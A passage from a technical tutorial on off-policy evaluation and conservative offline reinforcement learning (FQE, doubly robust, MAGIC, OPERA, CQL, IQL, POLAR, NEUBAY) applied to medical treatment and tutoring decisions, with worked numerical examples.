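| Shaky | Example | 20 | Shaky | 20 | 20 + 25 = 45 |
| Shaky | Problem | 20 | Sound | 20 | 20 + 42 = 62 |
| Shaky | Problem | 10 | Shaky | 10 | 10 + 25 = 35 |
| Sound | Problem | 44 | Sound | 44 | 44 + 42 = 86 |
| Sound | Problem | 40 | Sound | 40 | 40 + 42 = 82 |

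With so few combinations, the regression can average the targets for each one. In round 1, the averages are 25 for giving a shaky student an example, 15 for giving a shaky student a problem, and 42 for giving a sound student a problem. Round 2 adds the value of the next exercise under the target policy, which is 42 if the student is now sound and 25 if not. The new averages are 58.5, 48.5 and 84. A student who starts shaky should therefore score 58.5 points over the two quizzes.

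A simulation gives the same answer. In the records, half of the shaky students became sound after an example, so the expected total is $25 + 0.5 \times 42 + 0.5 \times 25 = 58.5$. The two methods' estimates start to differ when the regression has to generalise.

### When the policy leaves the recorded region

None of the six records shows a sound student receiving a worked example. An analyst evaluating a policy that gives examples to everyone therefore has no scores to average for sound students, but most regressions will still return a number. A simple regression predicts a score by adding an effect of the student's state to an effect of the exercise. Examples raised shaky students' scores by 10 points, so it adds 10 to the sound students' 42 and predicts 52, which is above the quiz's maximum of 50.

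If examples are redundant for sound students and their true average would be 36, the estimate of 52 is 16 points too high. In round 2, that estimate becomes part of the targets, so the estimate for a sound student over two quizzes is 104 instead of 72. The error grows by 16 points with each further exercise. With discounting, an error of $\epsilon$ at every step adds up to as much as $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times $\epsilon$ when the discount factor is 0.99.

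Theoretical guarantees for FQE therefore limit how far the new policy may depart from the old one. Wei and colleagues, whose version of FQE handles missing rewards, assume that the new policy's probability of any action at step $t$ is at most $1 + a/t^{\alpha}$ times the old policy's, with $\alpha$ above 1. Their guarantee thus covers only policies that move closer to current practice as treatment goes on. If $a = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the ratio can be 2 at the first step but only 1.01 at the tenth, and the product of all the ratios never exceeds 3.7. A deterministic policy that agrees with clinicians 80% of the time has a ratio of 1.25 at every step, which exceeds this limit from the third step on.

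FQE's accuracy also depends on how the analyst trains it. In *OPERA*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) ran four versions of FQE on records from a simulated hopping robot, varying only the shape of the neural network and the length of training. The policies' true values were between 232 and 246. The typical error was 12.5 for the best version and 243, about as large as the values themselves, for the worst. Training for too long generally made the Q-values explode. With real patients, nobody knows a policy's true value, so the analyst cannot pick the best version by comparing their errors.

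### Low variance can hide a large bias

An estimator's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose a fitted model overestimates a policy's value by 8 points with a standard error of 1, while an unbiased weighted estimate has a standard error of 10. The model's typical error is 8.1 points, compared with 10 for the weighted estimate. With four times as many records, the weighted estimate's error falls to 5, but the model's is still 8.0. The model's 95% confidence interval, about 2 points either side of its estimate, misses the true value in both cases. Resampling the records does not fix this, because the same regression has the same bias on every resample.

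Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, built two test problems, ModelFail and ModelWin. In ModelFail, the fitted model cannot represent the true process, so its error stops falling even as more data is added. In ModelWin, the model quickly becomes accurate and gives better estimates than importance-weighting methods.

Bias is easy to overlook when a study reports the estimated value as a death rate. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) learned a tube-feeding policy from the records of over 11,000 intensive-care patients. They used the relationship between returns and deaths to convert the policy's estimated value into a mortality of 18.8% (± 1.0 percentage points), compared with 22.8% under clinicians. This comparison relies entirely on past records. If the estimated value is too high, the converted death rate is too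 low, and the narrow margin does not reveal the error.

### Correcting a model with weights

A doubly robust estimator starts with the fitted Q-function's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Jiang and Li extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. For one trajectory, they work backwards from the last step:

$$D_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t\left[r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad D_{H+1} = 0$$

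Here $\rho_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\mu(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the ratio for step $t$ alone, and $\hat{V}(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat{Q}$ over the target policy's actions. The term in brackets is the prediction error. The estimate is the average of $D_0$ over all trajectories. If $\hat{Q}$ is zero everywhere, the method is ordinary per-decision importance sampling.

The five students from the previous section show the effect. Suppose a Q-function fitted to other students predicts 42 points for a problem as the second exercise and 26 for an example. For the first exercise, it predicts a total of 76 with an example and 66 with a problem. The target policy chooses its preferred exercise 80% of the time, so $\hat{V}$ is 38.8 at the second exercise and 74 at the first. For student A, who scored 35 after an example and 45 after a problem:

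$$D_1 = 38.8 + 1.6\,(45 - 42) = 43.6$$

$$D_0 = 74 + 1.6\,(35 + 43.6 - 76) = 78.2$$

Under ordinary importance sampling, student A contributed 204.8. The five students' contributions now range from 69.8 to 94.2 instead of 8 to 230, and the estimate is 77.8 instead of the impossible 105.3.

### What "doubly" means

The estimator is right on average if either the weights or the Q-function is correct. Take 100 similar students, of whom 25 received a worked example and scored an average of 80. The target policy gives everyone an example, so its true value is 80. The analyst has to estimate both the probability of receiving an example, which is really 0.25, and the score that follows:

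| What is correct | Estimated probability | Predicted score | Prediction alone | Ordinary weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Weights only | 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Prediction only | 0.50 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 65 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 125 |

In the second row, the 25 students beat the prediction by 30 points, and weighting each of them by 4 adds exactly the missing 30 points. In the third row, the weights are wrong, but they don't change the estimate because the average error they multiply is zero.

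When both are wrong, the bias in this example is the product of the two errors:

$$\text{bias} = \left(\hat{Q} - Q\right)\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\hat{\mu}}\right)$$

If the prediction is off by 5 points and the weights by 20%, the bias is only 1 point. But if clinicians or tutors choose an action more often than the analyst thinks, the correction can overshoot. In the last row, the doubly robust estimate is further from 80 than the uncorrected prediction.

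The Q-function should be fitted on records from different people than those used for the correction, because a regression fits some of the chance variation in its own data, which makes its errors look too small. Jiang and Li fit it on one half of the records, apply the correction to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. In a simulated driving task with 5,000 trajectories, a doubly robust estimate with a well-chosen split beat importance sampling on all the data for each of four target policies. In a sailing task, weighted importance sampling matched the doubly robust estimate for two of the four policies.

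Even a perfect Q-function cannot predict chance events in a patient's illness. The weights multiply this remaining randomness, so the variance can still grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can do better without further assumptions about the process. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) makes one such assumption, that the state is Markov, to replace the product of ratios with marginalised ratios. Its estimate is accurate if either the marginalised ratios or the value function is accurate.

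### Blending estimators: MAGIC

Thomas and Brunskill first reduced the variance of the doubly robust estimator by dividing its weights by their sum at each step, as weighted importance sampling does. In their simulations, this weighted version always had the lowest error of the methods that use weights throughout, sometimes by a factor of more than ten, although a good model on its own could still have a lower error.

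Their MAGIC estimator combines the two. It computes several estimates, each using weights for the first $j$ steps and the fitted model for the rest. It then averages them, choosing the shares that minimise the estimated squared bias plus variance. To estimate the bias, MAGIC measures how far each estimate lies outside a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. If the model's estimate is 90 and the interval runs from 60 to 95, the estimated bias is zero. If more data narrow the interval to 70–80, the estimated bias is 10. MAGIC can therefore rely heavily on a biased model when records are few.

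It did best in a problem whose state was partly hidden at first, as when a tutor does not yet know what a new student understands. It used weights for the early steps, where the model was wrong, and the model for the later ones. A version that could mix only the two complete estimates did much worse.

### Blending estimators: OPERA

Nie and colleagues' OPERA can combine any set of estimates $\hat{J}_1, \dots, \hat{J}_m$:

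$$\hat{J}_{\text{OPERA}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i \hat{J}_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i = 1$$

The analyst recomputes every estimator on many resamples of the records and chooses the shares $\alpha_i$ that minimise the estimated squared error of the blend. A share can be negative. For example, if one estimator is 4 points too high and another is 2 points too high, shares of −1 and 2 cancel the errors.

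The medical test used a sepsis simulator with eight combinations of treatments and up to 20 decisions. A patient who is discharged scores 1 and one who dies scores −1. In the harder version, the estimators could not see glucose level or whether the patient had diabetes. The mean squared errors, averaged over seven policies, were:

| State | Simulated patients | OPERA | Ordinary importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling | FQE |
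|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 200 | 0.221 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.245 |
| Complete | 1,000 | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| Partly hidden | 200 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.393 |
| Partly hidden | 1,000 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.309 | 0.408 |

OPERA had the lowest error each time, but its advantage over the best single estimator was clear only in the first row. FQE did worst when part of the state was hidden, and having five times as many patients did not reduce its error. All the errors are large. A mean squared error of 0.275 means a typical error of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 26 percentage points of mortality if every patient is either discharged or dies.

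Nie and colleagues included no educational task. Their other tests were single-decision problems, simulated robots and a four-step toy problem. In one version of the toy problem where part of the state was hidden, OPERA's error was more than three times that of weighted importance sampling, because OPERA gave too much weight to a poor estimator.

This happens because OPERA judges each estimator by comparing its results on resamples with its own result on the full records, so an estimator that is consistently wrong looks accurate. In a check on the sepsis simulator with part of the state hidden, FQE's true squared error was 0.098, but the resampling estimate of that error was 0.016. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that OPERA cannot produce a reliable estimate by blending estimators that are all unreliable.

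### Borrowing records from other hospitals or schools

A small hospital may have too few records for any of these methods, or may want to evaluate a drug it has never used. Pooling its records with those of other hospitals adds data, but it also adds bias if the hospitals differ. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, propose a compromise for single decisions. They split the expected reward at site $k$ into two parts:

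$$q_k(x,a) = g(x,a,\phi(k)) + h(x,a,k)$$

Here $x$ describes the patient, and $\phi(k)$ is the group of similar sites that includes site $k$. The method assumes that all sites in the group share $g$, while $h$ is specific to each site. It predicts rewards by regression, then corrects the predictions with records from the whole group, weighted to allow for differences in patients and treatment habits. Each action that the new policy would use must have been tried at one or more sites in the group.

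The regression can be wrong about the overall level of rewards as long as it gets the differences between sites right. Suppose a drug leads to 80% survival at hospital B and would lead to 70% at hospital A, which has never used it. If the regression predicts 75% for B and 65% for A, B's records show that its prediction there is 5 points too low, and adding 5 points to the prediction for A gives the correct 70%. If it predicts 75% for both, the same correction gives 80% for A, which is 10 points too high, and A has no records of the drug that could reveal the error.

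Natsubori and colleagues tested the method on data from a video app, with 30 videos as the actions and ten simulated sites. When the target site had only one record per video, the best alternative, a regression on the site's own records, had a mean squared error 6.79 times as large as the method's, which corresponds to a typical error 2.6 times as large. When users were assigned to sites in another way, the method's error was 1.16, compared with 2.18 for the best of four weighting and doubly robust alternatives. When 80% of the videos were new to the target site, the figures were 1.08 and 1.45.

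The video test favoured the method because the sites differed in their users and in how they chose videos, but each user responded the same way at every site. In a test on synthetic data that gave each site its own effects, the best alternative's error with 50 local records was 2.46 times the method's. Neither test used data from hospitals or schools, and real hospitals also differ in staffing, equipment and record-keeping. For a sequence of decisions, the analyst would also need assumptions about how patients' conditions change at each site.

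### Comparing the estimators

All of these estimators assume consistency and no unmeasured confounding. They differ in what else they need:

| Estimator | Data needed | Further assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | Many matching trajectories; the number grows exponentially with the horizon | Coverage; correct action probabilities | A few people determine the result |
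| Simulation in a fitted model | Examples of every relevant state and action | Markov state; correct form for rewards and transitions | A precise estimate with a lasting bias |
| FQE | As for simulation | Markov state; a regression that can represent the Q-function | Extrapolation errors grow from round to round |
| Doubly robust | Fewer matching trajectories if the Q-function is good | Coverage; correct probabilities or a correct Q-function | Large weights multiply the remaining noise; both parts are wrong |
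| MAGIC | Enough to narrow the interval used to detect bias | Coverage; correct action probabilities | Trusts a biased model when data are few |
| OPERA | Enough for informative resamples | At least one estimator that converges on the true value | Favours an estimator that is consistently wrong |
| Cross-domain | Few local records, but many from similar sites | A single decision; correctly predicted differences between sites | Carries another site's results over to patients who would respond differently |

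Weighted or doubly robust estimates are the natural choice when horizons are short and action probabilities are known, as in many tutoring systems. For long hospital stays, weighting often leaves too few patients with substantial weight, so the analyst has to rely on a fitted model whose bias is hard to measure.

Agreement among several estimators doesn't show that their result is right, because their errors can have a common cause. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients whose severity nobody recorded, half received the drug and 34% of those died. If everyone had received it, the death rate would have been 25%, but importance sampling, FQE and the doubly robust estimator all give 34%. Importance sampling counts each treated patient twice, and FQE averages the treated patients' outcomes. The doubly robust correction is zero, so it leaves the estimate unchanged, and any blend of the three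 also gives 34%.

A flawed state has a similar effect. If it includes readings taken after the treatment, the error enters both the action probabilities and the Q-function, and double robustness does not protect against it. Disagreement between estimates is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the estimates come from separate sources, such as ordinary records and records from a hospital where a fixed protocol, rather than the doctor's impression of the patient, determined who received the drug.

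## Learning a policy that stays close to the evidence

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy at a time. To find a good policy in the first place, most methods start from Q-learning, which differs from fitted Q-evaluation in one term. FQE averages the next state's Q-values over the target policy's actions, while Q-learning takes the largest:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a')$$

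After the last round, the learned policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value in each state. An agent that can try every action often enough will find the best policy this way. With fixed records, the policy tends to choose actions whose Q-values are too high by chance.

### Why rare actions look best

Suppose treatment A worked for 240 of 400 similar patients, and treatment B worked for 3 of 4. Q-learning picks B. But a treatment that works only half the time will still work for at least 3 of 4 patients 31% of the time. A simple remedy is to subtract $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of cases:

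| Treatment | Cases | Average | Penalty | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The greedy rule picks B and the pessimistic rule picks A.

The problem gets worse with more actions. If 25 treatments each work half the time and doctors try each on four patients, there is an 80% chance that at least one will work for all four. Each estimate is right on average, but the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so its choice depends on the estimates' errors. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this dependence a spurious correlation.

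Q-learning then spreads the error to earlier decisions through bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to calculate another. Suppose doctors first choose between X, which leads to the state above, and Y, which leads to a state where the best treatment worked for 260 of 400 patients. If B's true success rate is 50%, the value of X is 0.60 and the value of Y is 0.65. Q-learning uses B's estimate of 0.75 as the value of X, so it chooses X and then B, and 50% of patients recover instead of 65%. With the penalty, the estimates fall to 0.55 for X and 0.60 for Y, so the policy correctly chooses Y.

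In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used a simulated hopping robot to show that an agent can learn poorly from records it did not produce. In one test, two agents learned from the same records at the same time, but only one controlled the robot that produced them. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second test, the records came from an expert. The learner soon moved away from the expert's actions towards ones it overrated, and its value estimates grew without limit. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced their data.

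### Copying the records

The simplest safe alternative is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy that predicts the recorded actions:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Behavior cloning uses no rewards or Q-values, so it can neither overestimate the value of an action nor identify which actions work. Learning from outcomes adds risk, so a method that does so is only worth using if it does better than cloning.

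Whether it does depends on who produced the records. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared their method, CQL, with cloning on D4RL, a collection of simulated robot tasks on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100:

| Task | Source of the records | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | An expert | 107.0 | 104.8 |
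| Walking robot | A random policy and an expert | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| Robotic hand with a pen | Human demonstrations | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Robotic hand with a pen | Human demonstrations and a policy cloned from them | 56.9 | 39.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze | Partial routes | 0.0 | 61.2 |

Cloning is hard to outperform when the records come from an expert, but it fails when the records mix good and bad decisions. In the maze, few recorded routes are good from start to finish, so the agent has to join parts of several routes. Joining parts of different records is the main way a policy can do better than anyone in them. In medicine, a policy would combine one patient's good early treatment with another patient's good later treatment.

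### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues turn the penalty in the first example into a method for sequences of decisions. Starting at the last step and working backwards, the method computes

$$\hat{Q}_t(s,a) = \hat{r}_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{T}_t(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat{V}_{t+1}(s') - \Gamma_t(s,a), \qquad \hat{V}_t(s) = \max_a \hat{Q}_t(s,a)$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ and $\hat{T}_t$ are the estimated rewards and transitions. Values that fall below zero or exceed the largest possible return are moved back to that limit. The penalty $\Gamma_t$ has to be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it exceeds the estimation error for every state, action and step at once.

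If the states and actions are few enough to count, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a penalty with the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ form as the example:

$$\Gamma_t(s,a) = \frac{C H \log(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n_t(s,a)}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of decisions, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of matching records, and $C$ is a constant. These penalties are very large. With 10 decisions, 500 states, 25 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, the penalty stays above 10, the largest possible return if each reward is at most 1, until an action has about 217 records in a given state and step. Few of the 125,000 combinations of state, action and step would have that many records in any hospital. In practice, analysts use smaller penalties, so the guarantee may not apply.

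### What the theory guarantees

Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best policy and $\hat{\pi}$ the learned one. If the penalty meets its condition, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 2\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\left[\Gamma_t(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy would produce, so the bound is small if the records cover those well, even if they cover little else. Earlier theory usually required the records to cover every state and action, or every policy under consideration.

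The case of a single decision shows why this works. Each penalised estimate is a lower bound on the action's true value, and the policy picks the action with the highest lower bound. The chosen action's true value is therefore at least the best action's lower bound, which is at most twice the best action's penalty below its true value. Suppose the penalties in the first example are valid. If A is the better treatment, the loss is at most $2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$, and the policy in fact loses nothing because it picks A. If B is better, the limit on the loss is 1.0, which guarantees nothing. The same reasoning works with any good policy in place of the best one, so records that cover a good policy are enough to learn one that is nearly as good.

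For a process whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, and $n$ trajectories that cover the best policy well, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le c\,d^{3/2} H^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(4dHn/\delta)}{n}}$$

| Factor | Meaning | Effect of doubling it, ignoring the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Recorded trajectories | The bound falls by 29% |
| $H$ | Decisions per trajectory | The bound rises fourfold, though the largest possible return also doubles |
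| $d$ | Features | The bound rises 2.8-fold |
| $\delta$ | Chance that the bound fails | Almost none |
| $c$ | A constant that depends on how well the records cover the best policy | The bound doubles |

Keeping the same bound with twice as many features would take about eight times as many patients.

The guarantee covers only chance errors in the estimates. Jin and colleagues assume that a recorded state and action lead to the same distribution of rewards and next states in the data as they will under the new policy. Unmeasured confounding breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients whose severity nobody recorded, the helpful drug looked harmful. The treated and untreated groups each had 500 patients, so both estimates receive the same penalty. The drug's estimate therefore stays lower, and the pessimistic policy never gives the drug.

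The bound also does not account for a badly chosen reward or a hospital whose patients respond differently. The linear version can fail too if the transitions are not linear in the chosen features.

### Restricting the choice of actions

Instead of lowering the values of rare actions, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, leaves them out of the maximum. In its simplest form, the target is

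$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, \mu(a' \mid s') > 0} Q(s',a')$$

For continuous actions such as drug doses, a generative model proposes actions similar to those in the records, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the Q-function picks the best one. If the process is deterministic, the simple version is guaranteed to do at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Patients' responses are not deterministic, so this guarantee does not cover them. Excluding only untried actions also would not help in the first example, because doctors did try B. An analyst has to set a minimum share of cases that an action must reach to be allowed. B makes up 1% of the cases, so a 5% cutoff would remove it.

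A cutoff treats all the remaining actions as equally well supported. CQL applies gradual pressure instead. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the usual regression:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat{\mu}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest Q-values. The next term pushes up the Q-values of recorded actions. Together they give a small penalty when the highest Q-values belong to common actions and a large one when they belong to rare actions. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, although the Q-values of individual actions may still be too high.

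With a small number of states and actions, a closely related version of CQL amounts to maximising the estimated return minus $\alpha$ times a measure of how far the policy departs from the records. For a single decision, that measure is

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat{\mu}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Always choosing A has a $D$ of 0.01, and always choosing B has a $D$ of 100. With $\alpha = 0.01$, always choosing B scores $0.75 - 1.00 = -0.25$, far below the 0.60 for always choosing A. The policy with the highest score gives B to about 8% of patients, compared with 1% in the records.

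This penalty depends on each treatment's share of the cases, not on the total number of cases. Suppose there were 400,000 cases of A and 4,000 of B, with each treatment's success rate unchanged. B would almost certainly be better, and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule would switch to it. CQL with the same $\alpha$ would still give B to only 8% of patients. Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ needed for a lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, so an analyst with more records should reduce it.

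### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking for the value of any unrecorded action while it learns. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. The algorithm fits a state value $V$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\,\left|\eta - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\right|\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

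At $\eta = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average value of the recorded actions, and as $\eta$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best one. In the two-treatment example, $V$ is 0.612 at $\eta = 0.9$ and 0.675 at $\eta = 0.99$, so a rare action has little influence unless $\eta$ is extreme.

The Q-function then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as its target. Fitting $V$ separately matters because a patient can do well by luck after a poor treatment. If the algorithm took a high expectile of the outcomes, it would overrate poor treatments that happened to be followed by good outcomes. Instead, the Q-function first averages over what happens to patients after each action, and $V$ is then fitted to a high expectile of those averages across actions.

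Finally, the algorithm clones the records with extra weight on actions that did better than $V$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[e^{\beta\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)} \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

At $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary cloning. In the example, the policy gives B to 1.5% of patients at $\beta = 3$ and to 47% at $\beta = 30$. IQL protects against invented values for untried actions, but four lucky cases can still influence the policy too much if $\beta$ is high. Its performance also depends on its settings. In one set of tests, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that raising $\eta$ too far cut the total score by 16.2% and leaving rewards unscaled cut it by 17.2%.

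### A pessimistic model of the patient

An analyst can also learn a model of how patients respond and make the policy avoid the parts where the model is uncertain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, do this for dynamic treatment regimes, the statistical name for rules that adapt treatment to a patient's whole history. POLAR estimates the transitions at each stage, measures the uncertainty $\Gamma_k$ of the estimate for each history $h_k$ and action $a_k$, and subtracts it from the reward:

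$$\tilde{r}_k(h_k,a_k) = \hat{r}_k(h_k,a_k) - c\,\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k)$$

POLAR then improves a policy step by step inside the model. It does not need the Markov assumption because each stage has its own transition model and uses the full history, but this design requires more data. With linear transitions, the number of patients needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $K^4/\epsilon^2$, where $K$ is the number of stages, so going from three stages to six would take about 16 times as many patients. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better for this class of problems.

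They tested the penalty in simulations with three stages, two treatments and between 50 and 20,000 patients. When the simulated doctors chose the best treatment 95% of the time, every version with a penalty beat the version without one, because the records held few examples of the other treatment. Small or zero penalties worked best when the doctors chose the best treatment only 55% of the time. With 200 patients and doctors who were right 75% of the time, $c = 50$ worked best, while $c = 100$ made the policy too cautious. The choice of $c$ mattered less as the number of patients grew.

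The team also applied POLAR to the first three treatment decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients. Each decision was a choice among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and the reward was based on organ-failure scores. The version with $c = 20$ had the highest estimated value, ahead of the unpenalised version and four other methods. One of those four, an unpenalised form of Q-learning, recommended first-stage vasopressor doses that Zhang and colleagues call dangerously aggressive. But the values were estimated by importance sampling on held-out records, so hidden confounding could have affected the comparison as well as the learning. The three decisions also cover only the start of most stays.

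In the example with treatments A and B, the methods behave as follows:

| Method | What it restricts | Main setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Every departure from the records | None | B for 1% of patients |
| Pessimistic value iteration | The value of rarely tried actions | Size of the penalty | A, with a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| BCQ | The actions available to the policy | Minimum share | A, with a cutoff above 1% |
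| CQL | Departures from the recorded shares | $\alpha$ | B for 8%, with $\alpha = 0.01$ |
| IQL | Learning from unrecorded actions | $\eta$ and $\beta$ | B for 1.5%, with $\beta = 3$ |
| POLAR | Rewards where the model is uncertain | $c$ | A, if $c$ is large enough |

### Saving data on drug combinations

All of these methods struggle when each combination of drugs counts as a separate action, because most combinations are rare. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, split the Q-function into one part per drug:

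$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s,a_d)$$

Each part can depend on the patient's full state but on only one drug. For five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, the analyst estimates 9 numbers per state instead of 25, and for five drugs that a doctor either gives or withholds, 6 instead of 32. A patient who received drugs X and Y now provides information about every combination that includes either of them.

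This form is exact if the patient's condition divides into separate parts, each affected by one drug, the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each part, and the policy chooses each drug using only the part that drug affects. It can also be exact in some cases where these conditions fail. Tang and colleagues tested the split version with a simulator and real sepsis records, and found that it did better than the standard one when data were limited, even though the conditions did not hold perfectly.

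If the drugs interact, however, the estimates are biased. Suppose X and Y each help alone but harm the patient together:

| Treatment | True value | Estimate if all four are equally common | Estimate if nobody received both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 58.8 | 50 |
| X only | 60 | 51.3 | 60 |
| Y only | 65 | 56.3 | 65 |
| Both | 40 | 48.8 | 75 |

With balanced records, the policy gives neither drug and misses the benefit of Y. If doctors knew about the interaction and never gave both drugs together, the policy recommends the combination they avoided. A count-based penalty prevents this only if it counts combinations, because counting each drug separately makes the untried combination appear well supported.

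The bias is less harmful when drugs reinforce each other, because the combination still ranks highest. Tang and colleagues show that if two drugs each add one point, the split version chooses correctly as long as their interaction subtracts no more than one point. A pharmacist may be able to judge whether the interaction is likely to stay within that limit, which is easier than estimating 25 separate effects from sparse records.

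### How conservative should a policy be?

A strongly pessimistic policy mostly repeats current practice, including its mistakes. If B in the first example really works for 75% of patients, choosing A means 15 fewer recoveries per hundred patients. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule would switch to B only after more than 25 cases at that success rate, but those cases will never appear if the hospital follows the policy and keeps choosing A.

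Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine conservative learning with targets that use several consecutive recorded steps instead of one. This keeps the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's value with a lighter penalty, and the method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) introduces NEUBAY, a Bayesian method that drops the penalty altogether. NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment, whose predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. It then searches for a policy that does well on average across the models, whereas a pessimistic method searches for one that does well under the worst of them. The policy bases its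 actions on what has happened so far, so it can infer during use which model is closest to the truth.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two options, one that works half the time in the records and one that nobody has tried. Over 100 choices, a heavily penalised agent always takes the known option and gets about 50 successes. The Bayesian agent tries the other option, say, ten times and keeps it if it works better. It gets about 80 successes if the new option works 80% of the time, and about 47 if it works 20% of the time. That risk is worth taking in a simulator, but in a hospital the ten trials would be an experiment on patients and would need the same safeguards as any other.

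NEUBAY uses no penalty and instead controls overestimation by simulating long sequences, often of 64 to 512 steps. It stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. Longer simulations give less weight to the possibly inflated Q-value at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. When the team made the simulations stop much earlier, the average score on D4RL's movement tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

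At its best settings, NEUBAY came close to the strongest conservative method on those tasks, which scored 83.6. It did much worse on the mazes, with 28.8 compared with 64.9. Across all 33 datasets, its results depended on the records:

| Records | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

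Hospital records often have narrow coverage because doctors follow guidelines and treat similar patients alike. In POLAR's simulations, a penalty also helped when coverage was narrow. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. All their tests used simulated robots, and they chose the settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which a hospital cannot do.

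Their results also show that a penalty is hard to tune. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY left the average score on the movement tasks almost unchanged, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. But on one hopping dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In POLAR's tests, $c = 50$ was the best setting in one simulation but too high for the sepsis records. The next section covers how to choose the penalty without trying the policies.

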